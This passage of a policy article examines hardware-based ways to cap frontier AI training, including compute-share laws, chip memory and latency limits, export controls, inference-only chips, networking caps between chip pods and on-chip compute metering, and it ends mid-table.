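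In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay isn't a cap, because it doesn't limit the size of the run. It is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time, and it doesn't bind other companies.

Some American proposals would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a developer that cuts the share it spends on making AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent and uses much of the rest to serve customers. They think auditors could measure the share to within about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to mislead them.

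A bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026 would turn this idea into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, these companies could devote only a set percentage of their compute to frontier research, including training. This would slow a company whose stock of chips stayed the same, but it wouldn't set a fixed limit on the size of a training run. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer that acquired 3.3 times as many chips would have as much compute for research as before.

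## Can limits inside a single chip cap the size of a model?

Limits inside a chip, such as too little memory to train a large model, make training slower and more expensive. They don't set a maximum model size, because a developer can spread one model over as many chips as it can buy and connect. A legal ceiling on training would therefore still need inspectors to enforce it.

### The memory a training run needs

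Training a model takes several times as much memory as storing its parameters. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, gives the standard count of the memory needed on chips that do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

| What the chips store for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, as a 16-bit number | 2 |
| Its gradient, as a 16-bit number | 2 |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
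| Two running averages based on past gradients | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

The 32-bit copy is needed because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam, a common method for deciding how far to move each parameter, uses the running averages. Together, these numbers make up the training state. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the figure of 16 bytes, but *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts only 12 because it leaves out the separate 32-bit copy.

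At 16 bytes per parameter, an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the training state of a model with 5 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 terabytes, or 81 H100s. In practice a chip can hold somewhat less training state, because it also needs room for the intermediate results of the forward pass. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and a training state of 24 gigabytes, but standard software in 2019 couldn't train it on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory.

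If a law halved the memory of every chip, Llama 405B would need 162 chips to hold its training state instead of 81. With a tenth of the memory per chip, it would need 810. Neither limit would have stopped Meta from training the model, because Meta used 16,384 chips to finish in a reasonable time. At the average speed its chips achieved, 81 of them would have taken 37 years. Together, Meta's chips had 1.3 million gigabytes of memory, about 200 times the size of the training state.

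Memory matters more to someone with few chips. MIRI would allow 16 unmonitored H100s, which could hold the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model. That is slightly smaller than the 91-billion-parameter model that 10^24 FLOP would train at 20 tokens per parameter. Memory also matters more for mixture-of-experts models. One with 2.8 trillion parameters could fit under MIRI's ceiling, but its training state would take up 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s.

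### Sharding and offloading

In plain data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the training state, so adding more of them speeds up training but doesn't make room for a bigger model. Sharding instead gives each chip only part of that state. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes three stages of sharding. The chips first divide up the optimizer state (the running averages and the 32-bit copies), then the gradients as well, and finally the parameters too. The table shows what each stage would do for 64 H100s, ignoring the memory needed for intermediate results.

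| What the 64 chips divide between them | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 5 billion parameters |
| Optimizer state | 4.2 | 19 billion |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2.2 | 36 billion |
| Everything | 0.25 | 320 billion |

When the chips divide everything between them (full sharding), each one fetches a layer's parameters from the others just before it needs them and discards them afterwards. This increases the traffic between chips. By the usual accounting, set out in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, a chip receives about two numbers per parameter in each training step under plain data parallelism and about three under full sharding. Faster links can therefore make up for scarce memory, so some proposals restrict the links instead.

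Offloading works even with one chip. It moves the training state into the ordinary memory of the computer that houses the chip, which is slower and costs less per gigabyte. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the AI chip receives one layer's parameters, does that layer's arithmetic and then frees the space. The computer sends the next layer's parameters while the chip is still working on the current layer. The chip sends gradients back, and the computer's ordinary processor uses them to adjust the parameters.

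Yuan and colleagues could train models of up to 120 billion parameters with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and a single H200, an Nvidia chip that has 141 gigabytes of its own memory. They used 12 bytes per parameter, so the training state of the largest model took up 1.44 terabytes, and ordinary memory became the limit. In another test, they increased a model from 28 layers to 180, which raised its size from 7.6 billion parameters to 43 billion. The space they set aside for it on the chip stayed at 3.8 gigabytes, and the chip lost only about a fifth of its speed. Making the layers five times as wide raised the requirement to 54 gigabytes. A chip with very little memory would therefore struggle with wide layers, but developers can split a layer between chips, as Meta did.

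Offloading doesn't save time. Yuan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, at 341 tokens per second. At that rate, training such a model from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter would take 26 years. Fine-tuning an existing one on 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days, and they designed the system for fine-tuning. On a set of mathematics problems, their models were as accurate as those trained by standard methods. A limit on chip memory would thus be least effective against further training of finished models, which MIRI also wants to restrict.

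### Does physics set a ceiling anyway?

Adding chips can't speed up a training run indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. The chips can't start on a layer until they have the previous layer's output, and they can't start on the next batch of text until they have updated the parameters using the last one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month run could get under these constraints.

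Efficiency falls first, because chips have to move data as well as multiply it. When more chips share a batch, each gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so smaller pieces leave the chip idle for more of the time, waiting for data. On an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, moving the data takes as long as the arithmetic when the matrices are about 900 numbers on a side. Developers can keep the pieces large by using bigger batches, but beyond a certain size a bigger batch barely improves the estimate of the gradient, so the extra arithmetic is mostly wasted.

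Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among chips. They looked for the run size at which chips fall below 80 per cent of the efficiency one chip can sustain alone.

| Chip | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |

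The H100 does slightly worse than the older A100 because Nvidia roughly tripled its arithmetic speed but only doubled the speed of its memory and links. Larger runs are still possible, but each extra chip contributes less.

A harder limit comes from latency, the short delay that every operation involves however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. Allowing for messages between chips as well, they assumed 9 microseconds. In their simplified model each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. The ceiling then follows in a few steps:

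- A model with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence, so each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion steps.
- At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 430 trillion parameters.
- By the 6ND rule, the run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Efficiency would begin to fall at roughly 15 times the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026, and latency would stop growth at more than 15,000 times that size. Beyond that point, adding chips would not allow a larger run in the same time unless the developer changed the shape of the model or the size of the batches. Developers would run out of money before reaching the latency limit, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

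These figures are rough because the ceiling depends on the square of several uncertain quantities. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simple formulas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. If useful batch sizes grow as fast as DeepSeek researchers have reported, training runs would stay efficient up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. A developer willing to wait six months instead of three could also complete a run four times as large.

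Better hardware raises the limits. If the H100 had a tenth of the delays, efficiency would begin to fall at 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. If all the chips in a cluster could communicate as fast as the eight in one server, the figure would be 4 × 10^29, and with both improvements it would be 5 × 10^31. Nvidia has since built a system, the GB200 NVL72, that connects 72 chips with the kind of fast links that used to join eight.

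A regulator could try to lower the natural ceiling by making chips worse, but the chips would have to be very bad. A developer that could assemble more than 3 million V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, could still efficiently carry out a larger training run than any known in 2026. On the same assumptions, lowering the latency ceiling to MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would require raising the minimum delay from 9 microseconds to about 43 milliseconds. The same 100-layer model would then need more than eight seconds to produce a single token. Chips would become useless for running models long before they became too slow to train them. Even with that delay, a developer could get a run 16 times as large by waiting a year.

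### What US export controls measure

The United States limits the performance of individual chips, but only for export. Its main measure is total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, based on either 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The rules of October 2023 put the strictest controls on chips that score 4,800 or more.

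A Chinese developer using chips just below that line would need 3.3 times as many as with H100s to get the same speed, or about 54,000 for a run like Meta's. To make this harder, the rules also use performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without it, a manufacturer could sell small, efficient chips that each fall under the limit, and the buyer could combine them. The strictest controls therefore also cover chips that score as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92, compared with about 19 for an H100.

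Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has become another criterion. It matters most when a model is answering, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each token and does little arithmetic with them each time. Training depends more on how fast the chip does arithmetic, so a rule based only on processing performance could allow a chip that was slow to train a model but fast at running one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved question which specifications best indicate a chip's suitability for training or inference.

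The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses both measures. Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed exports to China case by case, rather than generally refusing them, if a chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

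These limits restrict what a company can sell, but they don't cap the size of models. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so a Chinese buyer with 16,384 of them could repeat Meta's run in about the same 67 days. The condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule that comes closest to a cap is that exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has sold to customers in the United States, measured by total processing performance.

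Controls on sales also miss a developer that rents chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November to deal with this. It requires a licence for advanced chips meant for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there will end up in China. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

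### Chips that run models but can't train them

Another idea is to leave inference at full speed and block training altogether. This would let people keep using AI while preventing them from building larger models, but the two activities use almost the same arithmetic. In the forward pass, a chip multiplies a layer's parameters A by its inputs B to get the output C = AB. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, it starts from G, the gradient of the error with respect to C, and calculates two more products:

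GBᵀ and AᵀG

The raised T means the chip swaps a matrix's rows and columns. GBᵀ is the gradient for the layer's parameters, and the chip passes AᵀG back to the previous layer. A circuit that can calculate one of the three products can also calculate the other two.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI review, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered blocking backpropagation in the software that controls the chips. They rated its feasibility as low and estimated that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, if it was possible at all. An authority would probably have to replace the existing AI software with approved libraries and stop developers from writing code outside them. They thought allowing only approved programs would be easier than banning one type of operation, and rated its feasibility as medium, with 2 to 5 years of development.

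Scher and Thiergart were also more hopeful about manufacturing chips for inference only, which they rated as medium and 1 to 4 years away. Companies such as Groq and Amazon already sell chips specialised for inference, but designed them to run models efficiently, not to make training difficult. Scher and Thiergart cite a case of someone adapting Amazon's Inferentia chip for training, and they think others could do the same with little effort. To count as a safeguard, future chips would need to be especially inefficient at training. Some existing designs may come closer because they carry out operations in a fixed order.

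Restricting a chip to short, imprecise numbers wouldn't be enough to prevent training, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precision than inference. Developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, and MIRI's calculations for 16 H100s assume 8-bit training. Even a successful inference-only design would apply only to new chips, so the ones already in data centres could still train models.

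A manufacturer could instead try to slow one kind of work. Nvidia did this in 2021 with a limiter that halved how fast some of its gaming cards mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter failed because Nvidia released a driver that disabled it and miners later found other ways around it.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose putting such limits into circuits that software can't reach. With two colleagues at Princeton University, they designed four controls that restrict how a chip uses its internal memory. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all of a chip's cores share, and the fourth acts on the small memory inside each core. They tested the controls on a simulated Nvidia A100 running language models. To run a model, the chip first reads the whole prompt at once and then generates the answer token by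 token. The table shows how much performance each of these two phases lost when the researchers cut a resource to one eighth or made a delay eight times as long.

| What the control restricts | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
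| Access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

Each control adds very little circuitry, around 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer, and the slowdown takes full effect in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In tests on six other kinds of program, including scientific computing and graphics, the controls mostly slowed the programs much less than they slowed language models. Switching off some of the chip's cores, however, slowed nearly everything.

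Ma and Forzani designed the controls to slow down AI systems that start to behave dangerously. A chip would normally run at full speed, but a trusted authority could slow it with a cryptographically signed command. Ma and Forzani assume nobody can alter the circuits, even with physical access to the chip, which is a lot to assume for a treaty between rival states.

The experiments didn't include training, but the results suggest that it would respond much as reading a prompt does, because in both cases the chip processes many tokens together. In tests with different batch sizes, the controls on cache size and data rates became the effective ones somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. If training follows this pattern, those controls would slow it, but they would also slow any model reading a long document. The control on delay would mainly affect writing answers and would have almost no effect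 on training.

Even if the strongest control cut training speed by the full 80 per cent, a developer could make up for it by using five times as many chips. Meta's run would need about 82,000 chips instead of 16,384. With the original number, it would take 11 months.

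## Can chips be built so that only a few of them train together?

A networking cap would stop developers from training a model on thousands of connected chips to get round the limits of each one. Links would be fast within a small group of chips, called a pod, but so slow between pods that training one model across many of them would take impractically long. Each pod could still run finished models, since that requires little communication with other pods.

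Engineers could probably add such a limit to data-centre networks within two years, but building it into chips would take longer. With pods of 128 H100s, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about two decades instead of 67 days. The limit would do much less to enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which one pod could reach in less than eight months.

### Building the limit into chips

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a networking cap called a fixed set. A manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each chip to exchange data at high speed only with others in the same pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also calls this a fixed pod and compares it with an adjustable cap.

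In a fixed pod, the chips would stop working if they detected extra chips on their links or changes to their firmware, the basic software that controls them. With an adjustable cap, every chip would have a cryptographic identity and would exchange data only with chips whose identity it had verified. Each chip would also have a limit on how many others it could exchange data with, which only a regulator or another trusted authority could raise. A licensed developer could then build a bigger cluster than other owners could.

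The adjustable cap suits a licensing system, but attackers could try to forge the command that raises the limit. A fixed pod makes repairs harder. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a replacement has to join the pod without giving the owner a way to add unauthorized chips. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Either design needs a component that can detect how many chips are connected. Cluster-management software can detect all of them, but the chips' owner can alter the software. A chip or a network switch is harder to alter, but it can detect only its immediate neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encryption instead. Each chip would encrypt everything it sent, and an authority would control the size of a pod by deciding which chips received the keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but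 it would probably need more of them for its direct links to other chips. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, because encryption also protects customers' models from theft.

All of this assumes that owners can't tamper with the hardware. If they could compromise even a few devices, they might use them to connect pods that should be separate.

### Slowing the network instead

Scher and Thiergart propose a version for chips that data centres already own. The operator would arrange the chips in pods and connect the pods through equipment with a physical switch, which would set the data rate to either the usual 400 gigabits per second or 1 megabit per second. Inspectors would check the switches with cameras and random visits. They might also have to shield each pod against hidden radio links, because even a 5G phone's 500 megabits per second could be enough for training across pods.

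The inspectors wouldn't need access to the code, the model or the data. Many other ways of checking a data centre require the operator to show what its chips have been doing, and a gap in the records might conceal a banned run. A pod on a slow connection can't contribute much to a large run whatever its chips are doing, so the operator wouldn't have to account for what the pod computes.

The limit would also be easy to undo. Inspectors would notice if an operator flipped the switches back, but detection wouldn't deter a state that had decided to break an agreement openly. A limit built into the chips, by contrast, would last as long as the chips did.

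### How slow the links have to be

Scher and Thiergart worked through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 H100s. Meta divided its chips into groups of that size for most of the training.

They started with the traffic that training produces. In each training step, a pod has to send out its gradients and receive the average of everyone's. At two bytes per number, they put a full set at 812 gigabytes. Meta's steps covered 16.8 million tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes 4.1 × 10^19 operations. Its 16,384 chips could do that in 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs

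812 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

in each direction.

Running the model produces far less traffic, because only text goes in and out. According to Meta's measurements, 16 H100s can read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 could read roughly 40,000. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify one of them. The pod therefore needs

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

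or 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 KB/s. Training thus takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

A limit anywhere in that gap would block training as Meta did it. But researchers have found ways to reduce communication during training by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction from each, or 10,000-fold in total, based on experiments with much smaller models. A pod would then have to exchange 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds. To slow even this improved training about a hundredfold, they chose a limit of 125 KB/s.

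| Traffic in one direction for a pod of 128 H100s | Rate |
|---|---|
| Training, with full gradients at every step | 131 GB/s |
| Training, with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB/s |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Writing answers | 17 KB/s |

At the suggested limit, one full set of gradients would take 75 days to leave a pod. Meta's run had about 930,000 steps, so repeating it without better methods would take around 190,000 years. With the 10,000-fold saving, each exchange would take 18 hours and the whole run about 19 years. One pod working alone at the same average speed would need about 23 years, so the other 127 pods would save the developer only about four years, even if the better methods did not reduce the model's quality.

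Scher and Thiergart present the limit as an illustration. Setting a real one would require AI companies to explain how they train and run their models, and somebody would have to revise it as methods changed.

### Splitting the model between pods

Pods could also share a training run through pipeline parallelism, passing each other intermediate results instead of gradients. For a given number of tokens, this can involve much less data, so a limit designed to stop the exchange of gradients might not be tight enough to prevent this.

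To check, Scher and Thiergart imagined an operator with 128 pods of 128 chips that claims to be running finished models. In fact it is training one very deep model, with a different part in each pod. They assumed that each token's intermediate result consists of 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, which favours the cheat, since Llama's layers pass on 16,384. A link of 125 KB/s could then carry

125,000 ÷ 10,000 = 12.5 tokens per second

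Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this rate to 1,250 tokens per second. Meta's cluster processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times as many. At 1,250 tokens per second, processing Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take almost 400 years.

The limit passes this test, but it is less certain to do so in the future. The amount of data passed between layers depends on how wide they are, and developers widen them more slowly than they increase a model's total size. A much larger model would therefore need only slightly more bandwidth between pods. A developer trying to evade the limit could also choose unusually narrow layers, and new model designs might allow stronger compression.

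### What the limit would do to ordinary use

A limit of 125 KB/s would make a pod almost useless if it applied all the time. Loading Llama into the chips' memory would take about 75 days, as long as sending out its gradients. Scher and Thiergart propose letting the operator switch to the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Somebody would then have to check what passed through the fast connection, since it could also carry gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) suggests loading models through a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that the operator was allowed to send them to the pod. Loading a model also moves data in only one direction, while training across pods needs traffic both ways.

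Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They connected two servers, each with two A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Training two small language models produced 2 to 3 GB/s, and answering text prompts produced about 10 KB/s. They also tried a training method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps. It cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the prototype's alarm.

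The prototype shows that the difference in traffic is real and easy to measure, but it provides little evidence about security. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to fake. The test also used only four chips running small models, so it provides little evidence about a large data centre, where developers split each model across many servers.

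An image contains far more data than a page of text, and Scher and Thiergart thought their limit might rule out generating images, audio and video. In the prototype, image generation reached about 700 KB/s. That was below the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for their own setup, but more than five times the limit suggested in 2024. Short videos caused less traffic than images because they took longer to compute.

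If traffic grows in proportion to the number of chips, however, going from four chips to a full-sized pod of 128 would raise the peak for images to about 22 MB/s. That exceeds the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart think improved training might need, so no single limit could allow the images and block the training. They suggest restricting most pods to text and monitoring the rest more closely. Compressing the images would also help.

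Faster chips create a similar problem for text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a modern chip running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, can handle up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 such chips needs 1.4 MB/s, 11 times the 125 KB/s limit. Training a model of that size by ordinary methods would take about 134 GB/s in each direction, assuming ten seconds per step. The same 10,000-fold allowance reduces this to 13.4 MB/s.

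The gap between inference and improved training would then be only about ninefold, so a limit that let the pod process text at full speed would slow such training by only that much, far short of the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart wanted. Their method could still work if the operator compressed the text, which they think could shrink it greatly, or accepted slower inference. But the comfortable margin in the Llama example depends partly on the speed of older hardware.

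### What one pod can do by itself

A networking cap doesn't restrict training inside a pod. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take in a single pod at the average speed of Meta's H100s.

| Training run | 16 H100s | 128 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 5 years | 7 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold for extra duties) | 50 years | 6 years |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 190 years | 23 years |
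| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 310 years |

A pod of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as MIRI assumes. Enforcing MIRI's ceiling would therefore require inspectors as well as the networking cap. The cap is better suited to a looser ceiling such as Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP, which a single pod could not reach in a human lifetime.

Smaller pods would make the cap stricter. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run Llama 405B, but Scher and Thiergart think inference gets substantially cheaper with larger groups, up to perhaps 128 chips. A regulator would have to choose between affordable inference and a tight limit on training. It would also have to lower the number of chips allowed per pod as chips got faster. One GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 chips, but at 16-bit precision it is about 40 per cent faster than 128 H100s.

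A networking cap can also limit the size of a model directly, because any chips added for their memory would be connected to the rest by a slow link. The 128 H100s have 10.2 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for the training state of a model with about 640 billion parameters. The owner could train a larger model by moving part of the training state into ordinary memory, so inspectors would have to limit that memory too.

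Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes an untested design that relies on this effect. The design would allow 125 MB/s per 72-chip pod, a thousand times MIRI's figure, and Lucid estimates at least a 350-fold slowdown for a model ten times the size of current frontier models. Very small pods could even prevent people from running large models. Scher and Thiergart mention pods of four chips, and four H100s couldn't hold Llama 405B even at one byte per parameter.

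The cap works best against pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from text and the chips exchange gradients throughout. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might eventually spend most of their compute on generating text for later models to learn from. That is inference, so the cap wouldn't slow it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have the same worry about reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the graded results. Most of that work is also inference. Some methods of adapting a finished model change only a small fraction of its parameters, which leaves fewer gradients to send.

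Neither pair tested how well these methods would work under a limit. A pod of 128 chips could break MIRI's separate rule on further training without them, since it could reach that rule's limit of 10^23 FLOP in 23 days with no outside connection.

### How soon it could be ready

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of both versions in 2024. Ansari rated them again in April 2026 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as part of a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware.

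| Version | 2024 rating | 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Slower links between pods, set outside the chip | High, 1 to 2 years | Near-term |
| Limit built into the chip | Medium, 3 to 5 years | Speculative |

Both ratings put the network version closer, but they differ on the chip version. Ansari uses "speculative" to mean an idea without a clear path to implementation. Ansari based the rating on what engineers have publicly demonstrated so far, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long development would take with strong government support. A design that nobody has started to build could fit both descriptions. Either way, the limit would apply only to new chips.

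The network version has advanced since 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a small engineering team could install basic monitoring software in a couple of weeks, and they report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with programmable network processors. Most of the remaining work is on security. Both the operator and the inspectors must be able to trust the equipment, and the pods must have no other way to communicate.

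Ansari also writes that nobody has calculated which limit would stop frontier training but permit other demanding computing. That overlooks Scher and Thiergart's example, though it deals only with AI. Scientists use similar chips for work such as weather simulation, which can also need fast links between many processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test such programs, so it is still unknown how much a limit would hinder science.

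### The H800

The United States has already tried a much milder restriction on the speed of links between chips. From October 2022, its export rules covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100 but had links that ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s.

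DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. According to the company's technical report, this took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model and its software to send less data between servers and to keep the chips computing while data was in transit. By the 6ND rule, each chip averaged about 330 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 400 trillion for Meta's H100s. The two models are too different to attribute all of that gap to the slower links, but the links didn't prevent a run about three times as large as MIRI's ceiling.

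In October 2023 the United States dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the H800 under the controls.

The episode is weak evidence about networking caps, because the rule slowed the connections inside a server, which a networking cap would leave alone, and it slowed them by only a little over half. The H800s could still send data between servers at 50 GB/s each, so a group of 128 had 6,400 GB/s, which is about 50 times what Llama's gradients require and 50 million times MIRI's suggested limit. DeepSeek showed that good engineers can cope with moderately slower links, but nobody has tried to train a frontier model over links as slow as the ones Scher and Thiergart propose.

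When US officials dropped the old criterion, they also asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining many chips to train powerful models. According to Ansari, one resulting proposal would limit communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s. If the limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 128 chips could communicate at up to 128 GB/s, almost exactly what it needs to train Llama with full gradients exchanged at every step. Even 1 GB/s for the whole pod would be about 76 times what the improved methods might need, and 8,000 times the limit in Scher and Thiergart's example.

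## Can chips count their own operations and stop at a limit?

Slow links between pods don't limit what a single pod can compute, so 128 H100s could still pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in months. Chips that counted their own operations and stopped at a limit would prevent that. Engineers have designed meters for this purpose, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that on-chip metering was technically plausible and still had no working prototype.

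A meter on each chip wouldn't be enough to cap a training run. Thousands of chips share the work of a large run, so somebody has to add up the records from all the chips used in that run. The meters would also have to withstand tampering by the chips' owners.

### How a metered chip would work

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

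- When the owner switches the chip on, its allowance is zero and it can't compute.
- A secure circuit on the chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to an outside authority.
- If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The result is a licence.
- The circuit checks the signature with a matching public key built into the chip. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to the allowance.
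- Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls.

The circuit generates a new number each time, so the owner can't use a licence twice or copy one from another chip. Kulp and colleagues at RAND called a similar scheme offline licensing. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because a licence can arrive by any route, including on a hand-carried storage device.

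The chip needs regular permission to continue because its owner could block a command to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on every chip. Each would have its own allowance and control some small but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Errors in any part of a chip spoil its results, so to get past the limit an owner would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging anything else.

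A chip could also slow down when its allowance ran out. Al Ramiah and colleagues would accept either a shutdown or a severe slowdown. In RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, Meta's 67-day run would take 18 years.

The length of a licence also determines how much computation an authority approves in advance. At the average speed of Meta's H100s, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Licences for 90 days of work would let 16,384 chips perform 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An authority that became worried on the second day would have to wait for the licences to run out. With daily licences, it would never approve more than 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP at a time. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that operators have time to restore a failed connection.

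### A processor that checks the rules

Petrie's circuits enforce a single numerical limit, but a broader design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) could enforce many kinds of rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes in detail how each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would monitor the chip's work and could block anything that breaks a rule.

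FlexHEG's two central requirements are that nobody can bypass the check and that authorised parties can change the rules without replacing the hardware.

To prevent a bypass, Petrie and Aarne would put the processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. The processor could repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results, so it wouldn't have to rely on the chip's own records. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It would also encrypt what the chip sent, so that only approved chips could read it. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take roughly 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

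The rules would be software so that they could be changed, and the processor would accept a new version only with enough valid signatures. The parties to a treaty could then lower a cap as algorithms improved. Owners might not want to install a stricter version, so each licence would state the oldest version it allowed, and a chip with older rules would stop.

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other kinds of meter.

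| Meter | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
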